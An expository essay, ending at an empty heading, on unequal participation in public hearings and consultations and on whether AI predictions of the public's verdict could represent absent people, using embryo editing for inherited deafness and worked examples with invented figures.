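# Unequal participation in public deliberation, and whose views an AI prediction of the public's verdict would represent

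## The objection to real public processes and the proposal to predict instead

Public deliberation is discussion among members of the public about a policy question, usually before someone in authority settles it. It takes place in public processes, which are procedures that let members of the public help decide a question, such as open hearings, written consultations, citizens' panels and referendums. People often recommend these processes when a new technology creates a choice that nobody had before, because knowing how the technology works isn't enough to judge whether its use is acceptable. Critics reply that the people who take part are seldom representative of the people affected. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now predict many survey answers, and some researchers have begun to explore using software to estimate what each member of the public would answer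 instead of holding a public process.

A person's verdict is their answer to whether an option is acceptable, and a public's verdict is the answer it gives as a whole. A predicted verdict is an AI system's estimate of either.

### Editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness

Cohen (2019), in *Deaf couple may edit embryo’s DNA to correct hearing mutation*, interviewed Yevgenievna, a deaf woman near Moscow who gave only her patronymic. She was weighing an offer from the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov to edit one of her embryos. She and her husband each have two copies of a mutation in a gene called GJB2, and anyone with two copies has some degree of hearing loss. Their daughter has no hearing. Because a child receives one copy of the gene from each parent, none of the couple's embryos would have a working copy. A clinic therefore could not help them by testing embryos created by in vitro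 fertilisation and choosing which to transfer, so Rebrikov proposed editing. He was talking to four other couples in the same position, according to Scientific American's *Russian “CRISPR Baby” Scientist Has Started Editing Genes in Human Eggs*.

The husband was ready to go ahead. Yevgenievna described herself as "both for and against the experiment". An edit can miss some of an embryo's cells or damage DNA elsewhere, and she asked, "Which is better: to hear music or be suffering from cancer?" Several hearing specialists had told her a deaf child with a cochlear implant (a device that stimulates the auditory nerve) would be the better choice. She would take part only if Russian regulators approved.

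The Guardian (2026) noted in an editorial that no country allows edits that a child could pass on, and that 70 have laws against them. US scientists have nevertheless used a more precise technique to edit human embryos that were not meant for pregnancy. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* quotes a colleague of theirs reacting, "The cat's out of the bag". Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, profiled Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

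Even if the company succeeds, someone would still have to decide whether to permit heritable editing, and South Africa is now trying to involve its public in that decision. In 2025 the country's research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its guidelines after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates raised concerns and called for wider consultation. That consultation began with a national dialogue in Pretoria in October 2026, which reached no decision. One of its conclusions, reported in Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), was that even reliable editing would leave open who could afford it, whether anyone would misuse it for eugenics, and what it would mean for people who live with genetic conditions. Asking everyone is appealing because geneticists have no special authority on these questions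 and the edits would affect descendants who have no say in them.

The effect on people who already have the condition is especially contentious for deafness. A deaf writer in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Gene editing may soon be able to cure inherited deafness* (2020) rejects the assumption that deafness needs a cure and says the dominant view of deafness needs fixing instead. The writer was responding to a gene therapy in mice, but the complaint also applies to embryo editing. Yevgenievna, who is also deaf, wanted hearing children. Deaf people disagree about this, and one deaf person's opinion is weak evidence of another's.

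Not everyone accepts that the public should decide. At the Pretoria meeting, the legal scholar Donrich Thaldar proposed treating heritable editing as part of constitutionally protected reproductive autonomy, so that the state would have to justify any restriction. Majority disapproval might not be enough to justify one. The dispute over prediction is among people who want a public verdict but disagree about how to obtain it.

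### Three arguments

1. **The exclusion argument.** Organized, wealthy and majority groups take part in real public processes more than others do. Minorities and disabled people take part less, and future generations cannot take part at all. The verdict of such a process therefore belongs to its participants, and not to everyone whom the decision affects.
2. **The inclusion argument.** An AI system could estimate the verdict of every person affected, including people who never attend anything, and combine the estimates into one. The result would take in those whom the real process leaves out.
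3. **The relocation objection.** Somebody has to build the system, choose its data and commission the prediction. A predicted verdict therefore includes nobody new, and it moves the decision to whoever controls the prediction.

The exclusion argument rests on a claim about attendance, which anyone can check by comparing a list of participants with a census. The argument does not by itself support prediction, because flaws in a public hearing do not make a model accurate. The Pretoria dialogue shows how unrepresentative attendance can arise without ill will. It opened a conference on cell and gene therapy, which was more likely to attract researchers than a cross-section of South Africans, and it concluded that future guidance would need a wider range of public and patient views.

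The inclusion argument has some experimental support. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, develops an idea he credits to César Hidalgo. Each citizen would have a digital twin, a model of their answers built from data about them, which would express preferences on far more questions than anyone has time to study. In his test, Brazilian volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates for president in 2022. Language models trained on some of the choices predicted the others more accurately than the assumption that people always prefer proposals from the candidate on their own side. Adding such predictions to a random sample of the participants also gave a better estimate of what all the participants wanted than the sample alone. But because the participants had volunteered, the result leaves open how well the method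 would work for people who never volunteer, who are the people the inclusion argument is about. Hidalgo's idea also addressed a different problem, citizens' limited time and attention.

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used records of small groups of people in Britain who had tried to agree on a statement about a divisive question. Each participant wrote an opinion, read a draft statement and criticized it, and an AI mediator then revised the draft. The researchers trained language models to write the criticisms in the participants' place. They judged the models by whether the group would end up with a statement worth as much to its members as the one they would have reached themselves. The trained models came close to that standard even when they replaced every participant's criticism,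 although another model, not the participants, estimated how much people would agree with the final statement. Each substitute also worked from an opinion that its human counterpart had already written on the same question, and a person who stayed away would have left no such opinion. Jarrett and colleagues say they built the models for simulation and do not advocate them as substitutes for human accountability in decisions.

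The relocation objection rests on the premise that human choices shape AI systems at every stage, from selecting a model and its training data to making later adjustments. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes this point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*. The same chapter warns governments not to treat simulations as a substitute for their duty to involve citizens. It makes a partial exception for future generations, whom synthetic citizens might usefully represent in long-term policy. This exception is odd because people who do not yet exist have the best claim to need a stand-in, but they are also the one group whose real verdicts nobody can collect to check the stand-in's accuracy.

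The relocation objection and the inclusion argument can both be partly right. A model might estimate everyone's verdict correctly while a few people decide which question it answers and whether to publish the result. An official who chooses the date of a public hearing and the wording of its question has similar power, so the objection also depends on showing that prediction makes the problem worse.

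### Four meanings of having a voice

Much of the disagreement depends on what "having a voice" means. It could mean being present, as Yevgenievna would be if she went to a public hearing on embryo editing. It could also mean being heard, which her presence wouldn't guarantee. She reads lips and picks up some sound through a hearing aid linked to a wireless microphone, so if the speakers turned away or ignored the microphone, she might be unable to follow the discussion or reply. It could mean having her interests count, which might happen even if she stayed at home, for example because an official had read her interview and gave weight to it. Or it could mean having the power to authorize whoever speaks for her and to dismiss that person afterwards.

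The political theorist Suzanne Dovi makes a similar distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she divides presence into attendance, voice and voting, where voting means having the authority to determine the outcome. A group can have one of these without the others. For example, ten deaf people in the audience without an interpreter have attendance but may have neither voice nor voting.

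At most, a predicted verdict counts a person's interests. It does not let her take part in the deliberation or raise a consideration that the designers of the question overlooked. A prediction would reduce Yevgenievna's comparison of music with cancer to a yes or a no. She had also ardently opposed cochlear implants two years before she chose one for herself, so a digital twin built from her earlier answers might have kept predicting that she opposed them.

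An AI that counts people's interests could act as their delegate or as their trustee. A delegate follows the expressed wishes of the people represented, while a trustee follows the trustee's own judgment of what is best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told his electors that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would betray them. Researchers usually test AI representatives as delegates, by comparing their answers with what people said, as *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) points out. The paper argues for also considering models that act in people's best interests even where their decisions depart from people's immediate preferences. For example, a delegate model of a deaf person who opposes editing would answer no. A trustee model might answer yes if its designers had assumed that hearing is in everyone's interest, which is the assumption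 the deaf person objected to.

### Pitkin's kinds of representation

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) remains the usual starting point for sorting out such cases. To represent, in her definition, is to make present again, and she distinguished several ways of doing it. Representatives have authorization when they obtained their position by a recognized procedure, such as an election. They are accountable when the people they represent can punish them for acting against their wishes, typically by voting them out. The theorist Jane Mansbridge adds a milder sense of accountability, in which representatives must explain what they did and why. Descriptive representation is a matter of resemblance: if one person in fifty is deaf, an assembly resembles the population in that respect when one member in fifty is deaf. Substantive representation is a matter of conduct, and means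 acting in the interest of the people represented. (Pitkin also recognized symbolic representation, which depends on whether people accept the representative as standing for them.)

Someone can easily represent a group in some of these ways and not others. If deaf voters elect a hearing politician who fights for their interests, that politician represents them in all of these ways except descriptively. A deaf adviser whom a minister picked without asking other deaf people may represent them only descriptively.

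An accurate model of everyone would do well on resemblance, since its spread of answers would match the population's. It would provide substantive representation to the extent that the decision followed those answers and the answers reflected people's interests. It would lack authorization and accountability unless somebody arranged for them separately, but it could become a representative without either. The philosopher Wendy Salkin describes informal representatives, who speak for a group simply because an audience treats them as doing so. Salkin's examples are not AI systems, but a health ministry that took a model's output as "what deaf people think" would be treating the model in much this way, whether or not any deaf person had agreed.

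An open hearing is not much better in this respect. The people who attend are unelected, though they need no authorization to speak for themselves. Those who stay at home have no spokesperson whom they chose or could dismiss. A predicted verdict might be a gain for them, because it would represent them in one sense, by estimating their views, while the hearing does not represent them at all. This is the best argument for prediction, and it depends on the estimates being right for the people about whom the least is known.

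### An invented population of 1,000 adults

An example with invented figures makes the arguments easier to test. A community of 1,000 adults has to say whether to permit editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness, and the authorities call a hearing. A well-organized group of 100 supports the practice. Another 20 are deaf signers (deaf people who use a sign language), and the remaining 880 are the general public.

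| Group | Adults | Share who approve | Number who approve | Share who attend | Number who attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organized supporters | 100 | 90% | 90 | 20% | 20 |
| General public | 880 | 45% | 396 | 2.5% | 22 |
| Deaf signers | 20 | 10% | 2 | 5% | 1 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 48.8% | 488 | 4.3% | 43 |

The low approval among deaf signers is an assumption. Objections like the deaf writer's make it plausible, but no survey stands behind the 10%.

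True support is 90 + 396 + 2 = 488 of 1,000, or 48.8%, if every adult's verdict counts equally. The community would narrowly say no, though 13 more approvals would change the result. Organized supporters are a tenth of the adults but nearly half of the audience in the hall, so a clear majority there will approve if those who attend think like the rest of their group. Deaf signers are twice as likely to attend as the general public, but only one of them is there. There is a one in ten chance that this person is one of the two who approve, and then no deaf opponent would be in the room.

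A perfect model would return 488. Officials in a real community would not know that figure or any of the approval rates in the table, and would see only 43 people in a hall.

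## How to measure who is missing from a public process

To test the exclusion argument, an analyst must first decide who is affected, because no one can count as missing until that is settled. The analyst then compares each group's share of the people affected with its share of the participants. Timing the speakers and checking whether anything they said changed the result is worthwhile only after these two steps.

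### Deciding who is affected

When a town planning board considers a new block of flats, some of the people who would gain most are those who would move in, but they may live outside the town and never hear of the plan. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) make this point about the towns around Boston in *Who Participates in Local Government?*. They still had to compare the speakers at planning meetings with the state's list of registered voters in each town, because nobody keeps a list of would-be residents.

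A voter register leaves out children, non-citizens and adults who never signed up. Registered voters also tend to be older and whiter than residents overall, so comparing speakers with them probably understates how much the speakers differ from residents. The list for the invented community of 1,000 adults includes every adult by assumption, but it also leaves out children and future generations. Every later figure depends on which list is used, and choosing one is partly a moral judgement about whose verdicts should count.

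### Comparing participants with the people affected

A group's participation gap is its share of the people affected minus its share of the people who take part. These are the gaps at the invented hearing on embryo editing:

| Group | Share of the 1,000 adults | Share of the 43 who attend | Participation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organized supporters | 10.0% | 46.5% | −36.5 points |
| General public | 88.0% | 51.2% | 36.8 points |
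| Deaf signers | 2.0% | 2.3% | −0.3 points |

A positive gap means that a group is underrepresented. The general public has a large gap. Deaf signers have almost none, even though only one of the 20 takes part, because 1 in 43 participants is close to their share of the population. For small groups, an analyst should therefore report how many members take part as well as the gap.

Studies of real meetings find smaller gaps than this. Einstein and colleagues searched the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns from 2015 to 2017. They found 3,123 people who had commented on housing projects and matched 2,580 of them to the state's voter file. These speakers were 58.7 years old on average, compared with 50.9 for other voters, and 43.3% were women, compared with 51.3% of other voters. They had also voted about twice as often. Because the voter file doesn't show who owns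 a home, the researchers looked up the 85 speakers from one town, Arlington, in the property register. Renters made up 39% of the town and 22% of its speakers, a participation gap of 17 points.

In *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, Martin and Venugopal (2026) used speech-recognition software and a language model to transcribe more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 Californian cities and pick out the speakers' names. They then matched over 100,000 participants to voter records. White non-Hispanic people made up 62.3% of the participants and 45.9% of other registered voters. The participants were also about four years older on average and somewhat more likely to be men, homeowners and Democrats. A little of the racial difference may come from the matching, because it succeeded for about 68% of the names that a model classed as white and about 55% of those it classed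 as African in origin.

About one registered voter in 1,000 speaks at a Californian council meeting in a given year. Roughly a quarter of the speakers came more than once, and they made 62% of all appearances. An analyst who counts appearances instead of people will therefore give these repeat speakers more weight.

Gaps also depend on how much an activity demands. For *Voice and Equality* (1995), Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady surveyed Americans about their political activity. In the richest families, 86% of people reported voting, compared with 52% in the poorest. For giving money to a campaign, the figures were 56% and 6%. The book attributes inactivity to a lack of time, money or skills, a lack of interest, and not having been asked. Speaking at a council meeting seems closer to donating than to voting. Martin and Venugopal compared their 16-point racial gap with gaps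 of 7 points among voters in the 2022 elections and 19 points among Democratic donors, although the comparison groups differ somewhat.

Lijphart (1997) argued in *Unequal Participation* that low turnout in elections means unequal turnout, biased against people who are less well off. Full participation would remove such gaps, but a modest rise in participation at a public meeting does not necessarily narrow them. Californian cities with more speakers per resident had larger age gaps. When cities stopped letting people speak by video or telephone, fewer people spoke, but the makeup of the speakers did not clearly change.

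### Calculating support in the room

Unequal attendance distorts the verdict only if the groups that attend more also think differently. A formula puts the two together:

Support in the room = Σ (group size × attendance × approval) ÷ Σ (group size × attendance)

Here Σ means the sum over all groups, attendance is the share of a group that comes, and approval is the share that approves. For the invented hearing the upper sum is:

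- organized supporters: 100 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 18
- general public: 880 × 0.025 × 0.45 = 9.9
- deaf signers: 20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.1

That makes 28 people who approve. The lower sum is 20 + 22 + 1 = 43 people who attend. Support in the room is 28 ÷ 43 = 65.1%, while true support is 48.8%. An official who went by the hearing would therefore get the verdict backwards. (The fractions of a person appear because these are averages, and the calculation assumes that the people who attend think like the rest of their group.)

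Low attendance alone does not bias the average. If every group sent 4.3% of its members, expected support in the room would be 48.8%, the same as among all 1,000 adults. The error comes from the covariance between attendance and approval, which measures how much the two vary together. Across the 1,000 adults, it is the average of attendance × approval minus the product of the two averages, or 0.028 − 0.043 × 0.488 = 0.0070. Dividing this by the average attendance of 0.043 gives 0.163, so the hearing overstates support by 16.3 points. The same covariance would produce a larger error if average attendance were lower.

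Officials who knew the size of each group could try to correct the figure by giving each group's attendees the weight of the whole group. This works well for the two larger groups if their attendees are typical. But the one deaf signer who attended would count as 20 people. The corrected figure would be 48.6% if that person disapproved and 50.6% if they approved, so one attendee would decide the whole community's verdict. A correct total also doesn't prove that a room is representative. If all 20 deaf signers came and nobody else changed their plans, support in the room would be 29.9 ÷ 62 = 48.2%, close to the true figure, but nearly one in three attendees would be a deaf signer.

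Real officials rarely know the approval rates, but Einstein and colleagues had an unusual substitute, a 2010 Massachusetts vote on whether to repeal a law that lets some developers of affordable housing bypass local zoning. In the places they studied, 56% of voters chose to keep the law. At the meetings, 63% of comments opposed the proposed housing and only 14.6% supported it. Even in Cambridge, where 80% voted to keep the law, only 40% of comments were favourable.

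Some of this difference may not be due to who attended. A person can support affordable housing in general and still object to the flats next door, so the same people might have voted one way and spoken the other. The study does show that matching the speakers to the population by age and sex would not have been enough to make their views representative. Older people and men were more likely to speak, but among the speakers neither age nor sex predicted opposition to new housing. The researchers think people came because they expected the harm to fall on their own street, while the benefits would be spread thinly over a whole region.

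### Speaking time and influence among those present

The political theorist Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that participation is unequal if some kinds of people routinely speak more than others. Iris Marion Young, another theorist, also objected to the style of discussion, which she thought usually rewards assertive and confrontational speech and so favours men. She added that a strict demand for reasoned argument disadvantages people who make their points through stories and experience. If a discussion about editing embryos made that demand, a deaf woman's account of her childhood might count for little, however relevant it was.

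Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker tested Sanders's claim with an experiment in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012). They put 470 Americans into 94 groups of five and randomly varied the number of women from none to five. Each group had to choose a principle for redistributing money that its members would later earn by correcting spelling mistakes, and a roll of dice decided whether it needed a majority or a unanimous vote. Separate microphones recorded how long each person spoke. With perfect equality, each member would have had 20% of the group's speaking time.

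| Women in the group | Majority rule: average man | Majority rule: average woman | Unanimity: average man | Unanimity: average woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

A lone woman spoke for much less than her share of the time under majority rule, but close to her share under unanimity. The researchers explain that a group can't ignore anyone when it needs every vote. Unanimity also helped a lone man, who spoke for 28.9% of the time when he could block four women. Each figure comes from only six to ten groups, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

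The researchers measured influence by asking each member privately who had been most influential. People who talked more received more votes. Where women were in the minority, a woman received the most votes in 25% of groups under unanimity and 13% under majority rule, and no lone woman did so under majority rule. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, found that interruptions were part of the reason. When few women took part under majority rule, they received more hostile than supportive interruptions, and then both they and others saw them as less influential.

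The participants in the 2012 experiment were all white and non-Hispanic, the groups had no active moderator, and their decisions were not binding on anyone outside the laboratory. But records from real school boards show a similar pattern. According to the Anchorage Daily News' *speaking while female and at a disadvantage* (2016), researchers found that women who were outnumbered on a board spoke less than their share 88% of the time, while outnumbered men were not disadvantaged.

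Evidence from deliberative polls is more encouraging. In these polls, a random sample of the public discusses an issue in small moderated groups, questions experts, and answers the same survey before and after. Siu (2017), in *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, analysed five American polls with 1,474 participants in 99 groups. Men and women did not differ significantly in how long they spoke or in how many words or statements they contributed. In discussions of health care and education, non-white participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes, compared with 13 for white participants.

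Siu also checked whether opinions moved towards those of the privileged. After discussion, 51.5% of groups had moved closer to the average man's initial opinion, 54.2% closer to that of graduates, 52.6% closer to that of people with higher incomes and 48.4% closer to that of white participants. All four are near the 50% expected by chance, although in one poll 71.4% of groups moved towards the graduates. These percentages don't measure how far each group moved. Siu also helps to run the Stanford centre that works on these polls.

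These studies don't separate the effect of moderation from the effect of asking people for individual answers. Four of the five polls took place online, where software made people queue to speak and moderators could mute anyone who went on too long. But a deliberative poll also asks each person for an individual answer at the end, so nobody has to win a group vote, and none of the studies varied moderation while keeping that feature constant. The studies also measured different kinds of influence, and a group can regard its most talkative man as influential even if he has changed nobody's mind. A reasonable reading is that inequality in speech is common in unmoderated groups and that a well-designed process can remove much of it.

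### Organized interests and mass comments

Many consultations have no meeting to observe. When a US federal agency plans a rule, it must usually publish a proposal, invite written comments from anyone and consider them before it issues the final text. Researchers can then compare the comments with the agency's changes. *A Bias Towards Business?*, by Jason and Susan Yackee (2006), did this for over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that businesses influenced the final rules and other commenters did not, and that business influence grew with the business share of the comments. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, appears to be describing the same study when it puts that share at 57%, against 6% for public interest groups.

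One possible reason is that firms supply material an agency can use or can't safely ignore. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters examined 90 Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings on toxic substances. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* recounts their finding that regulated firms wrote the vast majority of the detailed comments, the kind the agency had to answer to satisfy the courts. Firms also dominated the informal meetings.

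Financial rules show a similar imbalance. Kimberly Krawiec studied the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading on their own account, and found that financial firms, their trade associations and their lawyers accounted for about 93% of the meetings that regulators held on it before publishing their proposal. Measuring influence therefore requires looking at such meetings as well as at public comments. Counting how often an agency mentions a comment is not enough either. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came without any change to the binding text.

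Advocacy groups sometimes send agencies thousands of letters from supporters. These campaigns can bring in people whom agencies seldom hear from, but they can also make the usual participants seem more numerous than they are. *Public Pressure*, a study of these campaigns, treats who organizes the letters as decisive. AI makes it easier to create the appearance of a crowd with letters that don't look alike.

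In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for much of Southern California voted 7–5 against rules that would have added fees to gas water heaters and furnaces. It had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. Government Technology, carrying a Los Angeles Times report, says the platform generated the comments and that they may have swayed the board. Planning Magazine says only that AI may have helped generate them. Environmental and health advocates have asked officials to investigate whether much of the opposition was fake, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?*. The number of comments doesn't show whether a real resident approved each one. If residents did, the comments were like form letters with more varied wording. Otherwise, at least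 some were submitted under invented names or under real people's names without their approval.

A 2023 British government consultation on smoking and youth vaping shows how much bots can distort a result. The public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a study of it in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), the health department classed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as coming from bots and accepted the other 27,921 as genuine. Nearly all the bot responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) cites a newspaper report that 79.6% of the valid responses supported the government's plans. If the department had counted every response, support would have dropped to roughly 19%, assuming that every genuine respondent answered the question and every bot said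 no.

The department excluded the suspect responses, and the ban went ahead. Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's classification or find out who was responsible. News reports called the senders AI bots, but the flagged responses contained only multiple-choice answers, so a simple script could have produced them. The responses were also easy to spot because almost all of them answered the same three questions. Thousands of differently worded letters would be harder to tell from real ones.

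The room-support formula can handle mass comments if we replace attendance with the number of comments per person, which can exceed one. Suppose the invented community also accepted written comments, and one organized supporter used software to submit 200 approving letters under different names. Apparent support would rise from 28 of 43 to 228 of 243, or 93.8%. The formula would be useful only if an official knew how many people had sent the letters.

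### Wealth and policy outcomes

Equal attendance and equal speaking time might still make little difference if governments listen mainly to the rich. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 proposed policy changes from American surveys between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. For each change, they estimated support among middle-income people and among people near the top tenth of incomes, and recorded which side the main interest groups took. The government adopted 18% of the changes that about one in five affluent people favoured, and 45% of those that four in five favoured. After accounting for the affluent and the interest groups, they found that the opinions of middle-income people had almost no separate effect.

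Middle-income and affluent people usually want the same policies, which leaves few cases to tell their influence apart. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals. The affluent got their way on 53% of those and the middle-income group on 47%. Peter Enns (2015) argued that even where the two groups' levels of support differ, they tend to rank policies in the same order, so a government that followed either group would adopt much the same policies. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the statistical model tends to underestimate the middle-income group's influence by a wide margin.

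These replies weaken the claim that ordinary Americans have no influence but do not refute it. Gilens and Page acknowledged that people with middle incomes often get what they want, but attributed this to agreement with the affluent, which they called democracy by coincidence. A win rate of 47% could reflect real influence or luck. The evidence that wealthier people take part more is therefore much firmer than the evidence that they control what governments do. The comparison is also between people with middle and high incomes, so we can learn little from it about the poor.

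### People whom the measures miss

The room-support formula leaves out anyone who cannot attend. If the invented hearing had no interpreter and the one deaf signer stayed at home, attendance for that group would be zero, and the group would drop out of both sums. Support in the room would rise slightly, to 27.9 ÷ 42 = 66.4%. The formula would give the same result whether people stayed away because they could not follow the hearing or because they did not care about it.

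An analyst could use the participation gap to detect that deaf signers were missing only if he or she had thought to treat them as a group and knew how many there were. Einstein and colleagues could not report gaps by race or income because the Massachusetts voter file records neither. Many such lists also omit disability. A researcher who finds no gaps in age, sex and homeownership has shown only that the participants are typical in those respects.

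People who attend and always lose are even harder to detect. Suppose all 1,000 adults came to the hearing and spoke for the same amount of time, and 600 approved of editing embryos while all 20 deaf signers objected. Every participation gap would be zero, and support in the room would match true support. The deaf signers would lose, which is an ordinary result of a vote. But if they also lost on cochlear implants, school places and interpreters, they would have taken part fully in a series of decisions about their own lives without ever affecting the result.

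An analyst could look for a group that keeps losing by counting how often the majority view within each group prevails over many decisions, as Branham and his co-authors did for income groups. The count can mislead, because a group that loses ten minor votes but wins the one it cares about most may be content. If a group loses every time, improving attendance would not change its record, and neither would a perfect prediction of all 1,000 verdicts if whoever combined them let the majority win.

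## Choosing which verdict to predict, and whose

Whoever commissions a model of the public's verdict has to choose what kind of verdict to estimate and whose verdicts to count. Accuracy tests can't settle those choices, because a model can be accurate about the wrong kind of verdict or the wrong people. In the invented community, the figure of 488 approvals out of 1,000 already depends on both choices, since it counts what living adults currently think.

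### Three verdicts that a model could estimate

A model could estimate the process verdict, which is what the actual hearing or consultation would decide. It could estimate the current verdict, which is what everyone affected thinks now. Or it could estimate the reflective verdict, which is what everyone affected would conclude after deliberating as equals.

| Verdict | Support in the invented community | What could check a prediction |
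|---|---|---|
| Process verdict | 65.1% | The hearing itself |
| Current verdict | 48.8% | A random survey |
| Reflective verdict | Unknown | Deliberative polls, for a few questions and a few people |

Suppose a health ministry asks a company to forecast the hearing on embryo editing. The company can train a model on the records of earlier hearings and compare its forecast with this hearing's result. A perfect forecast would be 65.1%, the expected support among the 43 people in the hall, and it would have to reproduce the overrepresentation of organized supporters. A model that predicted the community's true support of 48.8% would miss the hearing's result by 16.3 points.

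Jarrett and colleagues set their models a similar target, the outcome the group would have reached itself. This is a sensible test of whether a substitute preserves the result of a discussion, but it can't show whether the wrong people took part.

A random survey can check a prediction of the current verdict because it reaches people who never go to hearings, provided they answer. The check is weak when opinion is closely divided. A random sample of 400 of the 1,000 adults would have a margin of error of about 3.8 points, and about a quarter of such samples would show a majority in favour. To distinguish 48.8% from 50% with the usual 95% confidence, the surveyors would need answers from about 870 adults, leaving only about 130 verdicts to predict. In a large country, about 6,700 answers would be enough, a tiny fraction of the population. The sample of 400 would also include only about eight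 deaf signers, too few to test the predictions for that group.

The current verdict also depends on how researchers ask for it. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, cites a review of 41 studies that measured how much less people value a gain or loss because it comes later. The discount rates ranged from −6%, which means valuing later gains more than immediate ones, to infinity, which means giving later gains no value. Baum attributes much of this range to the researchers' procedures. In a survey on embryo editing, a question about personal use and a question about the law would also produce different current verdicts, because someone might refuse to edit their own embryo and still object to a ban.

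Many of the 880 members of the general public may never have thought about embryo editing before a surveyor asked. The reflective verdict is meant to address this by giving everyone a place in the discussion and time to think, which also makes it the most inclusive of the three. However, it is almost impossible to observe. Deliberative polls come closest, but each poll shows only where one sample ended up after one set of briefings. To learn how discussion changes people's answers, a model would need many examples of opinions before and after a fair discussion of the same kind of question, and there may be no such examples of deaf signers discussing embryo editing.

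A small error in a modeller's guess about the effect of discussion could change the predicted verdict. If discussion raised approval among the general public from 45% to 50%, total support would be 53.2%, whereas if it lowered approval to 40%, total support would be 44.4%.

The inclusion argument is about people who stay away from hearings, so it requires a model that predicts the current or the reflective verdict. But accuracy is easiest to demonstrate for the process verdict. A company could truthfully advertise that its model had correctly predicted the outcomes of hundreds of hearings, but this would not be evidence that the model could represent the views of people who missed them.

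### How far to go beyond what people say

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gives the most ambitious account of a reflective verdict. He asks what a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans should do. His first example is a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. He extends the idea to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and had matured further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

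Yudkowsky lists three ways in which an extrapolation can go wrong or lose its authority. Spread is unpredictability in what the person would want, muddle is self-contradiction, and distance is the difficulty of explaining the result to the person as they are now. Yevgenievna's volition was muddled, because she was both for and against the experiment on her embryo. A prediction that a deaf person firmly opposed to editing would approve of it after decades of study would have great distance.

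Yudkowsky recommends that people who want to help a friend stop where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. He thought the kind of AI he imagined would need different precautions, but a health ministry is made up of people with their own interests, so his rule for friends seems the better guide for it. The ministry could tell a deaf opponent which facts the model predicted would change her mind, and then ask whether they did.

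Baum doubts that more reflection always leads to better views. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, reasoned his way to the view that it is wrong to have children, which would end humanity if everyone acted on it. Baum also points out that a designer has to choose between solitary reflection and group discussion, and decide how long it should last. Yudkowsky favours group discussion because he expects other people to encourage niceness. Baum replies that groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members. Two honest designers could therefore model the same 1,000 adults and arrive at different reflective verdicts.

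### People who have learned to expect little

People sometimes adjust their wishes to what they think they can get. Philosophers call the results adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), a standard work on the subject, takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen often cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, soon after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows described their health as ill or indifferent. Sen thought the widows had come to accept their condition as normal, not that they were healthier.

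Long exclusion could have the same effect on a verdict. A deaf signer whose school never provided an interpreter might approve of editing embryos because she can't picture a deaf child getting a decent education. A survey that recorded her approval would be accurate, and so would a model that reproduced it. But her answer would partly reflect the school's failure, and officials might cite it as a reason to prevent deafness instead of hiring interpreters.

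A modeller predicting the reflective verdict could try to correct for this, but someone has to decide which answers need correcting. Hearing officials might suspect that deaf people who object to editing have merely grown used to being deaf. In the invented community, 18 of the 20 deaf signers disapprove. If a modeller counted 13 of them as people who would approve under better conditions, total support would rise from 488 to 501 and the community's verdict would change, even though nobody had changed their mind.

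Nobody can check such a correction directly, because we can't observe what the same people would think if they had never been excluded. Asking them whether they accept it gives some protection against officials who see adaptation only in answers they dislike, but people who have learned to expect little may also reject a correction that is right. If a person rejects the model's correction, it would be a mistake to use it in place of their own answer.

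### Deciding who has standing

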